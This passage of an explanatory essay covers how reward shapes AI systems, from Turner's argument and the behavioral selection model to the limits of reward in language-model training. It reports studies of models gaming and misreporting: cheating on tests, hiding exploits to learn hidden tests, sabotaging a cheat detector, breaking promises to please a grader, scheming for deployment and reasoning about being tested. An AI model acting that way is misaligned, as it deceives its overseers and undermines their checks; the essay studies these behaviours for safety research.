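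In this simple version, the robot develops a preference for whichever turning it happened to try first, even if both earn 1. Most practical algorithms therefore subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the reward the robot could expect anyway. Suppose left earns 1, right earns 0 and the baseline is 0.5. A left turn then counts as +0.5 and raises the probability of turning left to 0.62. A right turn counts as −0.5, which makes turning right less likely and so also raises the probability of turning left to 0.62.

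In a real network, the scores depend on a huge number of parameters. The algorithm adjusts each one in proportion to the reward and to that parameter's effect on the chosen action. The reward is only a multiplier, and the direction of the change comes from the network. If the robot turned left partly because it recognised a door number and partly because the wall was blue, the update tends to strengthen both reasons.

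The network does not have to receive the reward as an input. An engineer could delete the reward function after training and the robot would drive exactly as before. Some designs feed the latest reward into the network, and many add a second network that predicts reward to supply the baseline. A network can also get information about its reward indirectly, as when a language model opens the file that contains the tests for its code. But the update does not require the network to represent reward or to aim for it.

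### Turner's argument

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, concluded that he and much of his field had misdescribed what reward does. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. Such an agent would rather have the reward for eating pizza than the pizza. The definition is about choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

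Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also claims that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and is not a statement of how good an outcome is. He argues that designers should therefore choose rewards for the patterns of thought they produce.

The conceptual claim fits some of what engineers already do. When they gave the delivery robot +3 for each step towards the door, they didn't think a step was valuable in itself. But the +10 for a delivered parcel can both represent what the designer wants and train the network. Turner is right that these are different roles, but he goes too far if he means that a reward function can't have both.

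To support his prediction, Turner asks the reader to imagine going out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and the thoughts that led to the reward become more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might include "it'll be fun to hang out" and "the shop is nearby". Unless the person was already thinking about reward, there are no thoughts about reward to strengthen.

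He then imagines an AI whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the parts of the network that recognise rubbish and pick it up. Later, the AI learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but that would train it to press buttons, and an AI that cares about binning rubbish has no reason to want that. Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, says the AI would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values. He classes this as seeking power rather than reward, though the trainer could lose control of the button either way.

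Turner argues that evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet few people pursue it as such. The comparison is a reply to the objection that training selects agents for getting reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Selecting for reward also selects, just as strongly, for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red objects.

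This is a good answer to the claim that reward optimisers are inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely, because training doesn't select against them either. Turner argues that they are unlikely because an agent will learn to care about rubbish long before it has any idea of reward, and by the time it does, it will want to protect what it already cares about.

Some theorems guarantee that an algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. Turner thinks they don't apply to real agents, because they require the agent to explore everything. If they applied to people, anyone would eventually travel across the world to take a sufficiently rewarding drug. An AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

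Turner concedes that most people who don't need the food would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure were the same as reward, which he doubts, his definition would make them reward optimisers about pizza. He expects capable agents to care a little about reward. He wrote that he had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. In September 2023, he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its widely used successor PPO.

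### Agents that plan for reward

That note excludes a large class of agents. AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible moves and favour those with the best predicted results, so they maximise predicted reward by design. Turner agrees that AIXI, the extreme case, would maximise reward and kill everyone in the process, but he doesn't think real training approaches AIXI as it improves.

Even a planner maximises the reward it predicts, and that prediction may be wrong. If the recipient always sat at the end of the corridor in training, the delivery robot may have learned to predict the +10 reward there. If so, it will plan an efficient route to the end of the corridor even after the recipient has moved to a desk along the way.

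Whether a planner would tamper with its reward also depends on what it predicts. If the robot predicts the reading of a delivery sensor, taping over the sensor might look like a good plan, but this wouldn't help if it instead checks whether the predicted future contains a delivered parcel. DreamerV3 is a mixed case because it uses predicted reward to train the network that chooses its actions, but that network doesn't search when it acts.

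The essayist Gwern Branwen raised another difficulty, which is that "model-free" describes the training algorithm, and a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans internally. In 2025, Bush, Chung and colleagues found good evidence of this in an agent trained by a model-free method to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. They could read from the network's internal activity where it planned to push the boxes, and could make it follow a different plan by changing that activity. But the plans they found were about boxes and squares. Planning would make a network better at pursuing reward if it had that goal, but the Sokoban experiment gives no sign that a network acquires the goal by learning to plan.

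Developers also select, by keeping the training methods and models that score well and dropping the others. A company may therefore be maximising a score even if none of its networks is. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats training by reward and developers' choices as parts of one selection process.

### Different motives with the same score

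Mallen and Shlegeris picture a network as many patterns of computation, each influencing the AI's actions in some situations. A pattern gains influence when the actions it promotes lead to its selection. Under simple reinforcement learning, those are the actions that earn reward. They say a pattern has a motivation if it promotes the actions it predicts will bring about a particular result.

A network could earn the maximum reward with any of three kinds of motivation. A reward-seeker pursues reward itself. A schemer has some long-term aim, such as making paperclips, and collects reward so that developers will deploy it with that aim intact. The third kind is a kludge, a patchwork of narrower motivations that together earn just as much. For example, a coding AI might have one motivation for passing tests and another for getting high scores from the network that predicts human ratings.

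The motivation that developers intended often earns less reward than some other motivation would. Suppose a programming task has ten tests, one of which is wrong, and the AI gets a point for each test it passes. An AI that cares about correct code earns 9. An AI that also writes a special case for the wrong test earns 10. If the baseline is 9.5, the update makes the AI more likely to write the special case and less likely to write only correct code.

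However, the AI has to try the special case before training can reinforce it. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models probably finish training without trying some cheats that would have earned reward. They therefore treat the ability to earn reward as one influence on an AI's motivations, alongside what it learned from text and how easily a network can represent each motivation.

One argument for expecting general motivations is that a kludge of narrow motivations has nothing suitable for a new kind of task, while a reward-seeker can work out what will score well. Each new task therefore strengthens the general motivation. This argument is weaker if developers use only a few reward functions, because one narrow motivation for each would be enough.

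Developers could look for reward-seekers by credibly offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless, which Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test. A reward-seeker accepts, even though this prompts the developers to train the motivation away, while a competent schemer refuses because it wants to be deployed. So a company that relied on honest tests could remove its reward-seekers but still have schemers.

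Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour, so it only makes predictions once someone has specified the motivation. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them. It also says that distinctions between motivations matter because AIs that behave almost identically in training may act in radically different ways once deployed.

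### Wrong goals and cheating

The experiments of Langosco and colleagues are the classic evidence that success in training doesn't determine which goal an agent learns. The agent that ran past the coin gave up a reward of 10, so it was hardly optimising for reward. In another experiment, agents earned reward by opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they later became plentiful, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. They had learned to value the keys, which had only been a means to the reward.

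These small networks are weak evidence about systems that have a concept of reward. Nothing in the networks' inputs could have revealed that an engineer was scoring them, whereas a language model is trained on text about rewards, tests and graders before it receives its first reward.

Language models also cheat. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

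When asked whether such cheating proves him wrong, Turner replies that "reward hacking" covers two different things. An AI that writes the expected answers into its code has found an unintended way to meet the specification. A reward optimiser would try to increase the reward number itself, and might overwrite the function that computes it. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a series of increasingly serious exploits to see whether they would rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials.

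Turner's distinction is sound, but as he acknowledges, a lack of tampering doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing reward. An agent could choose every action for the sake of reward and still leave the reward function alone, perhaps because it expected to be caught. Its written reasoning may not be much better evidence. "To get a higher reward, I should do X" could be a loose way of saying "to do well", or a phrase picked up from writing about AI. Or the AI might want the reward, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

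Turner also now thinks reward optimisers are more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce one spontaneously. A language model may already represent reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen those representations, and he no longer endorses his earlier argument from timing. The model's training text also includes claims that intelligent machines seek reward, and the model may come to represent itself as such a machine. His proposed test of the prediction about standard training requires the AI to interfere with the reward signal, which his original definition of a reward optimiser did not require.

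A study of reward hacking that Anthropic published in November 2025 bears on his conceptual claim. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks from Anthropic's real training where those cheats worked. One cheat was to make the program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12 per cent of cases.

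Further training on human judgements made the model behave well in ordinary chat, but it still misbehaved in some longer tasks that involved tools. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this behaviour as a natural example of a motivation that depends on context.

Another version of the experiment included instructions during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Both versions used the same reward function, so it alone can't explain the difference between the two models. The result fits Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on what was going on in the network when it acted.

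### Reasoning about the grader

Since 2025, researchers have looked more directly at whether language models pursue the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their output. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined saved copies of the model o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning before its safety training. They counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario. They call this metagaming, after the gaming term for using knowledge from outside the game.

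Metagaming increased during this stage, both in tests of safe behaviour and in hard engineering tasks. The share of safety test cases in which the model mentioned being in a safety test rose from 2 to about 21 per cent. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant. In one case, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

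Safety training had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 55 to 3 per cent of cases and misbehaviour from 95 to 1 per cent. In a programming task that is impossible to complete honestly, metagaming fell only from 62 to 58 per cent. In a third test, where the model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores too well, metagaming rose from 24 to 55 per cent and misbehaviour from 2 to 11 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model in the first test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

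Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and about 0.03 per cent of the model's sampled turns in ChatGPT. The model also took few successful shortcuts during the stage of training they studied, so a model can become preoccupied with its grader without cheating often.

Other companies' models show similar signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, and that this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's further finding that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the instructions nor the model had mentioned grading. They add that in Claude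 Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

A model can reason about its grader without letting that reasoning determine its answer, just as a student can wonder what the examiner wants and still write what she believes. Measuring how far a model follows its grader requires changing what it believes the grader wants and checking whether its behaviour changes.

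### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo, did this by training copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. They avoided stating the grader's preferences in the instructions, because models often recognise such statements as a test. The documents described what various parties wanted but never showed an AI acting on those wishes, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate.

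Many of the preferences concerned programming style, such as whether to build a list with an explicit loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. A model that starts using comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them may only have inferred that users like them too. So Højmark and colleagues set the grader's preferences against the users'. One copy of the model was given text in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy was given the reverse. The gap is the rate of comprehensions in the first copy minus the rate in the second. It is large and positive if the model follows the grader, and negative if it follows the users.

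They applied the method to four copies of o3, saved at successive points in the training stage that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 programming tests grew as training went on. It changed much less when the conflict was between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. However, the evidence for growth was mixed on two of the four tests they examined most closely.

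The most striking results came from a test of honesty, in which the model could finish a programming task only by using a tool that it had to promise a supervisor not to use. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that insisted on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The late copy of o3 broke its promise 87 per cent of the time with the first set and 9 per cent with the second. For the early copy, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

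In the 91 per cent of cases where the late copy kept its promise, it gave up the task and did what it believed the grader would reward. This is close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which chooses to get reward without doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same research, gives a plainer example. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray piece of data revealed a grader that rewarded even ones, a late copy of the model answered 4.

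These results call for caution, partly because Højmark and colleagues selected that example by hand. Turner's prediction concerns models that pursue approval for its own sake, and their measure doesn't distinguish these from models that pursue it for some further purpose. Both sets of documents also made the early copy break fewer promises than before, so they may have made honesty more prominent in general. Most of the tasks were short, and the copies of o3 had not had safety training. The evidence that the tendency grows comes from one training run.

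Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please one of the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader. They may be right, since training had moved the model towards the users. But the check is somewhat less convincing if they can explain away the cases that fail.

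A separate check used models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks. This training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more thoroughly. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, which suggests that gpt-oss-120b had acquired a fairly general tendency to please graders.

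These results count against the view that training by reward leaves a network indifferent to reward. They don't refute Turner's narrower prediction, because no model in these experiments clearly valued reward for its own sake or took control of the process that assigns it. But they show that a language model's behaviour can come to depend heavily on what it believes the grader wants, and that further training by reward can increase this dependence.

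### Which warnings depend on the goal being reward

Karnofsky's machine, which tampers with its own reward sensor, is a danger only if it wants reward. An AI that wants rubbish in bins gains nothing from a false sensor reading. The prediction that an AI will change its behaviour as soon as it learns that its grader has new preferences also depends on the AI wanting reward. A reward-seeker could therefore be fairly easy to control while it believes that a grader its developers control is scoring it. If it believes that nobody is grading it, it has no approval to pursue, and its developers can't be confident about what it will do.

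Other warnings apply to any system that learns from a flawed score. If cheating scores higher than honest work, and the system sometimes cheats, training will tend to make cheating more common, whether the system wants reward, wants to pass tests or has merely acquired a habit. A goal that coincided with a high score in training can also stop doing so later, as the coin agent's did. This can happen even without reinforcement learning. In 2018, Zech and colleagues found that a network for diagnosing pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. An AI might also seek power for the reasons Omohundro gave, without caring about reward.

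The remedies differ too. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the coin agent because running right no longer always earned reward. Similar retraining should work on a language model that habitually skips difficult tests. Without it, the model might keep skipping them even after learning that the grader had started to penalise this, whereas a reward-seeker might stop as soon as it learned of the penalty. But adding more varied tasks would not reveal a reward-seeker, because it could work out what each grader rewarded and score as well as an AI that aimed to do the tasks well. Højmark and colleagues worry that training such a model to behave better may only teach it more about what graders reward.

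## How much of a language model's ability comes from reward

A language model learns to predict trillions of words before it receives its first reward. Some researchers conclude that reward only helps the model use what it learned from text. Others think reward can build abilities that text doesn't supply, and some even think general intelligence needs reward from the start. Training on text and training on reward differ in how much information they give the network.

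### The information in a verdict

Information theorists measure information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and less on average if one was more likely. In pretraining, each token (a word or a piece of one) carries −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it. This is the loss described earlier, expressed in bits.

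Reward training on maths or code usually ends each attempt, or episode, with a single verdict of pass or fail. If a share p of the attempts pass, the average number of bits in the verdict is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, when half of the attempts pass. When 1 per cent pass, it carries only about 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always a fail. An untrained network guessing one token out of 100,000 would get about 0.0002 bits from each verdict, but almost 17 bits from being shown the right token.

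Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, made this kind of comparison famous in a conference keynote in December 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. He said that a machine gets a few bits of information from some of its attempts in reinforcement learning, and millions of bits per sample in prediction. A main example was predicting the next frames of a video, and he said that researchers didn't yet know how to make the cake. They have since had most of their success with text.

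In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that each token offers a language model about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an episode of long reasoning takes more than 10,000 tokens and yields at most 1 bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. An episode might run to a million tokens for tasks that take a skilled person an hour or two.

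If reward supplies so little information, a network shouldn't need many parameters to store it. John Schulman, who led the work on the algorithm PPO, and his colleagues tested this in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). They froze all the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and trained only a small add-on with 3 million parameters, fewer than one for every 2,000 in the model. With reward for correct answers to maths problems, training the add-on worked as well as training the whole network. The training involved about 320,000 attempts, so the reward supplied at most 320,000 bits. Small add-ons ran out of capacity when they were trained on large sets of example answers instead.

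A small amount of information can still make a large difference. The sign of the delivery robot's reward is a single bit, but it determines whether the robot finds the recipient or avoids him. Ord grants that his figures are only upper bounds, and that knowing whether a task succeeded may matter more than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) addresses why reward can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten training steps, which is hard to explain if only the number of bits matters. It argues that the bits from pretraining go toward predicting everything, whereas the few bits from reward are about the task. As evidence, it says that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well than training it by reward, even though fine-tuning gives a signal at every token.

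If passes earn 1, failures earn 0 and there is no baseline, a policy-gradient update on fresh attempts is the same as fine-tuning on the successful ones. Any advantage of reinforcement learning over such fine-tuning must therefore come from something else, and the baseline is a good candidate. With a baseline, the algorithm also makes failed attempts less likely, so its updates to habits that are equally common in successes and failures, such as a favourite turn of phrase, roughly cancel out.

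Both essays agree that reward can't replace pretraining in current systems. The 2026 essay says reward works when the desired behaviour is only a few bits away from what the model already does, and that learning a language from scratch takes far too many bits. Developers therefore often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model predicts text chosen to resemble the tasks it will later be rewarded for. Ord expects reward to produce deep skill in the tasks it covers, but few unplanned abilities like those that surprised the makers of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

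### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In most arguments about reward and reasoning, people cite an experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on examples of good answers. A simple program rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but did not score the quality of the reasoning.

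At each of 10,400 steps, the model attempted 32 questions, 16 times each. The algorithm, GRPO, is a policy-gradient method that uses the average reward over a question's 16 attempts as its baseline. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the model has a 1 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt, all 16 attempts fail about 85 per cent of the time.

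Training raised the resulting model, R1-Zero, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students. When it answered each question 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent. Its reasoning became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning, so DeepSeek used human-like examples and further training to make the released model, R1, more readable.

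R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. By Thinking Machines' count, it received at most 5.3 million bits from reward, less than a megabyte. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3, had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, or about 44 trillion bits if Ord's figure of 3 bits per token applies.

The experiment shows that a pretrained model can become excellent at solving competition problems without anyone demonstrating how to reason. It can't show where the reasoning came from, because the base model already solved some of the problems and its training text must have contained many worked solutions, including ones whose writers stopped to correct themselves.

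### One attempt and many

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether the abilities of models trained with reinforcement learning were already present in their base models. They gave both the same problems, with many attempts at each, and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct.

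Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. Its pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is 2 per cent, but its pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, is over 99 per cent. If training then raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its average pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while its average pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

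Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in maths, programming and picture-based problems. In one experiment, they used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model on 2,000 competition problems. The scores below are percentages.

| Problems | Attempts | Base model | After 450 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 1 | 9.9 | 42.5 |
| Training problems | 256 | 67.2 | 64.3 |
| Similar new problems | 1 | 10.2 | 28.3 |
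| Similar new problems | 256 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| MATH-500, another test | 1 | 34.5 | 76.3 |
| MATH-500, another test | 256 | 96.2 | 95.4 |

In a separate test on the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a reward-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training makes models more likely to find solutions they could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems they can solve.

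The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, because the losses at 256 attempts are small and appear mostly after long training. After 150 steps, the model scored 97.2 per cent on MATH-500 with 256 attempts, slightly more than the base model. Reinforce++, one of the other five algorithms tested, also slightly improved the scores at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems.

Lucky guesses are a more serious difficulty. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked from a school-level set, and for 5 of the 6 they checked from the AIME.

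But even a solution that looks reasonable can be partly luck. In one of the base model's AIME solutions that the paper reproduces as correct, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924, which is 100 too low. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805, also 100 too low. When it subtracts the second total from the first, the errors cancel and it reaches the right answer. The programming results show much the same pattern and are more convincing, since a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident.

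A high pass@k also doesn't make a model useful. Someone with 256 answers to a problem still has to find the right one, and without an answer key that may be as hard as solving the problem. Reward training does much of this selection in advance.

Later experiments support the claim that the base model can already produce many of the solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reward training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matched the single-attempt results of GRPO, a reward-training method, without reward training. It used a slower sampling method that favours whole answers to which the base model assigns high probability.

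### Random rewards

If reward mostly brings out existing abilities, it might work even when it carries little information about the right answer. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised for maths. The model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 before this training. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding the answer that the original model gave most often raised it by 27.1, and rewarding only answers known to be wrong raised it by 24.1. Assigning rewards by coin toss still raised it by 21.4 points.

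Random rewards rarely helped models other than Qwen. Several versions of Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo barely improved or got worse. On problems from the 2025 AIME, written after the models' training data ended, rewarding correct answers clearly worked better than the other rewards, even for Qwen.

Random rewards shouldn't push a model in any direction on average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while one with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. So the rule holds back rare tokens more than common ones, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to do.

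Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run it. It did this in about 65 per cent of its answers before training and in over 90 per cent afterwards. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for answers without it. Using code more often explains part of the gain, but the model must also have improved in some other way, because even if every answer had used code, a success rate of 60.9 per cent would be only 11.5 points above the starting score.

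Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised problems from the MATH-500 test. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards cause Qwen to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. Other researchers find that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve. They think bad rewards harm strong models less. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different models, prompts and settings.

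*Probe with Participation Trophies*, published in October 2026, compared two saved copies of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from after 5 billion more tokens of mid-training, or about a tenth of a per cent more text. Both copies then trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards, yet the outcomes differed, so the cause must lie in what the copies had learned from text.

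These experiments mainly show that a higher score after reward training is evidence that the reward taught the model something only if the same training with a useless reward fails to produce that score. As an easier check, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add that the trained model should at least beat the base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in its prompt. Random rewards can also do harm. In the controlled experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts made the model's output more random and badly damaged its abilities.

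### New abilities

Showing that reward can create an ability requires a task that the base model fails however often it tries. ProRL, the best-known attempt, was a 2025 project that trained a model by reward for much longer than usual. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL expanded the range of problems its model could solve in an area where the base model did poorly, two-dimensional puzzles made of letters.

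*RL Grokking Recipe* reports a cleaner test on a family of artificial programming puzzles, with 742 for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, Qwen3-4B, fully solved none of them in 128 attempts each. After reward training in stages, it solved them all. The training is hard to describe as making existing solutions more likely, because if the starting model could produce any, it did so too rarely for sampling to find them.

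The stages matter because a model that never passes can't learn from a pass-or-fail reward. Rewarding partial success, such as each test that a program passes, lets the model start learning sooner, as in the 20-step task discussed above. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* also found that a frequent and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour that its base model almost never shows, and presents this as a counterexample to the view of Yue and colleagues.

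Another method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, has a teacher help with them, and then uses reward to consolidate what the model has learned. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that this improved Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, whether they had 1 attempt at each problem or 256. But the teacher supplied the new ideas, so the result doesn't show what reward could have done alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that a small model can learn to solve problems its base model can't by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The stronger model in their experiment was DeepSeek-R1, which had learned partly from reward.

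Whether reward selects existing abilities or creates new ones also depends on the length of the task. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right 80 per cent of the time, and reward raises this to 99 per cent. On a 20-step problem, its success rate rises from about 1 to 82 per cent. The base model would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would show no new ability. On a 200-step problem, the trained model succeeds 13 per cent of the time, while the base model would need more than 10¹⁹ attempts to expect a single success. This is only a sketch, because real models can notice and correct errors, but it shows how reward could make long tasks possible for the first time without adding any new step.

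The public experiments are also small compared with what companies now do, and companies seldom publish how they divide their computing power. DeepSeek's figures imply that training R1 took about 5 per cent as many processor hours as training V3. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI claimed to have used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. These shares don't measure how much ability comes from reward, because on Ord's estimates the same computing power yields at least 10,000 times fewer bits of information in long episodes of reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

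### Reward from the start

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion to Yue and colleagues, in a position paper called *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*. They think prediction is the wrong foundation, because a network that learns to reason by predicting text mixes up its reasoning with the facts and phrases in that text.

Han and colleagues tested language models on algorithmic tasks in esoteric programming languages, which people mostly invent as jokes or puzzles and which seldom appear in training text. An algorithm for sorting a list is the same in any language, so a model that understands it should be able to apply it in a new language once it knows the rules. The models' skill transferred poorly, and the researchers conclude that the models' reasoning overfits to familiar material.

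Their remedy has three parts. They would use reward to train a network to reason from scratch, on artificial tasks that gradually get harder, and later transfer that reasoning to language. They would give the network only a small amount of text at once, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit. And they would keep its knowledge in a large external memory that a trained retrieval system searches.

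Go is a precedent for learning from reward alone. DeepMind's original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, and a later version that learned only by playing itself beat it. But a program that plays itself wins about half the time, so each game's result provides close to one bit of information from the start of training. A network that writes random tokens has no opponent of equal strength, and there are far more possible sentences than moves in Go. Yue and colleagues say this is why reward training for language starts from a pretrained model, and also why it struggles to get beyond one, since nearly everything the model tries comes from what it learned before.

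A sequence of artificial tasks might solve the problem of getting started, because the first tasks can be easy enough for random attempts to pass. It is less clear that the resulting skill would transfer to law or biology. The test with esoteric languages showed a weakness in the language models of the time, but that doesn't establish that another method would do better, let alone that general intelligence requires it.

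If reward is frequent enough, a model can learn things from it that its pretraining text did not teach. The rival view, that reward only selects among abilities that prediction has built, fits most of the experiments on ordinary reward training, but the artificial puzzles contradict it. Pretraining still determines whether a model sometimes earns a reward or never does.

### Sutton's criticism of language models

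Richard Sutton agrees with Han and colleagues that the industry chose the wrong starting point, but for a different reason. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said a system without a goal isn't intelligent, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He also said a language model has nothing to check its output against, since nobody tells it during a conversation what it should have said.

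In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton argues that discovery requires a system to produce variations, test them and keep those that work, as evolution and scientists do. In his view, ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which ones are good, so any valuable novelty is soon lost. He illustrates this with an old joke about research whose good parts aren't novel and whose novel parts aren't good.

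He thinks that imitation by language models can be very useful when it is cheaper or faster than the original, and that a summary shouldn't be novel anyway. He also accepts that some systems built on generative AI make real discoveries. His examples include AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a program can check, and Claude Code, which writes programs that either run or fail. He also lists AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it is an odd example because it learned mainly by predicting shapes that scientists had already measured.

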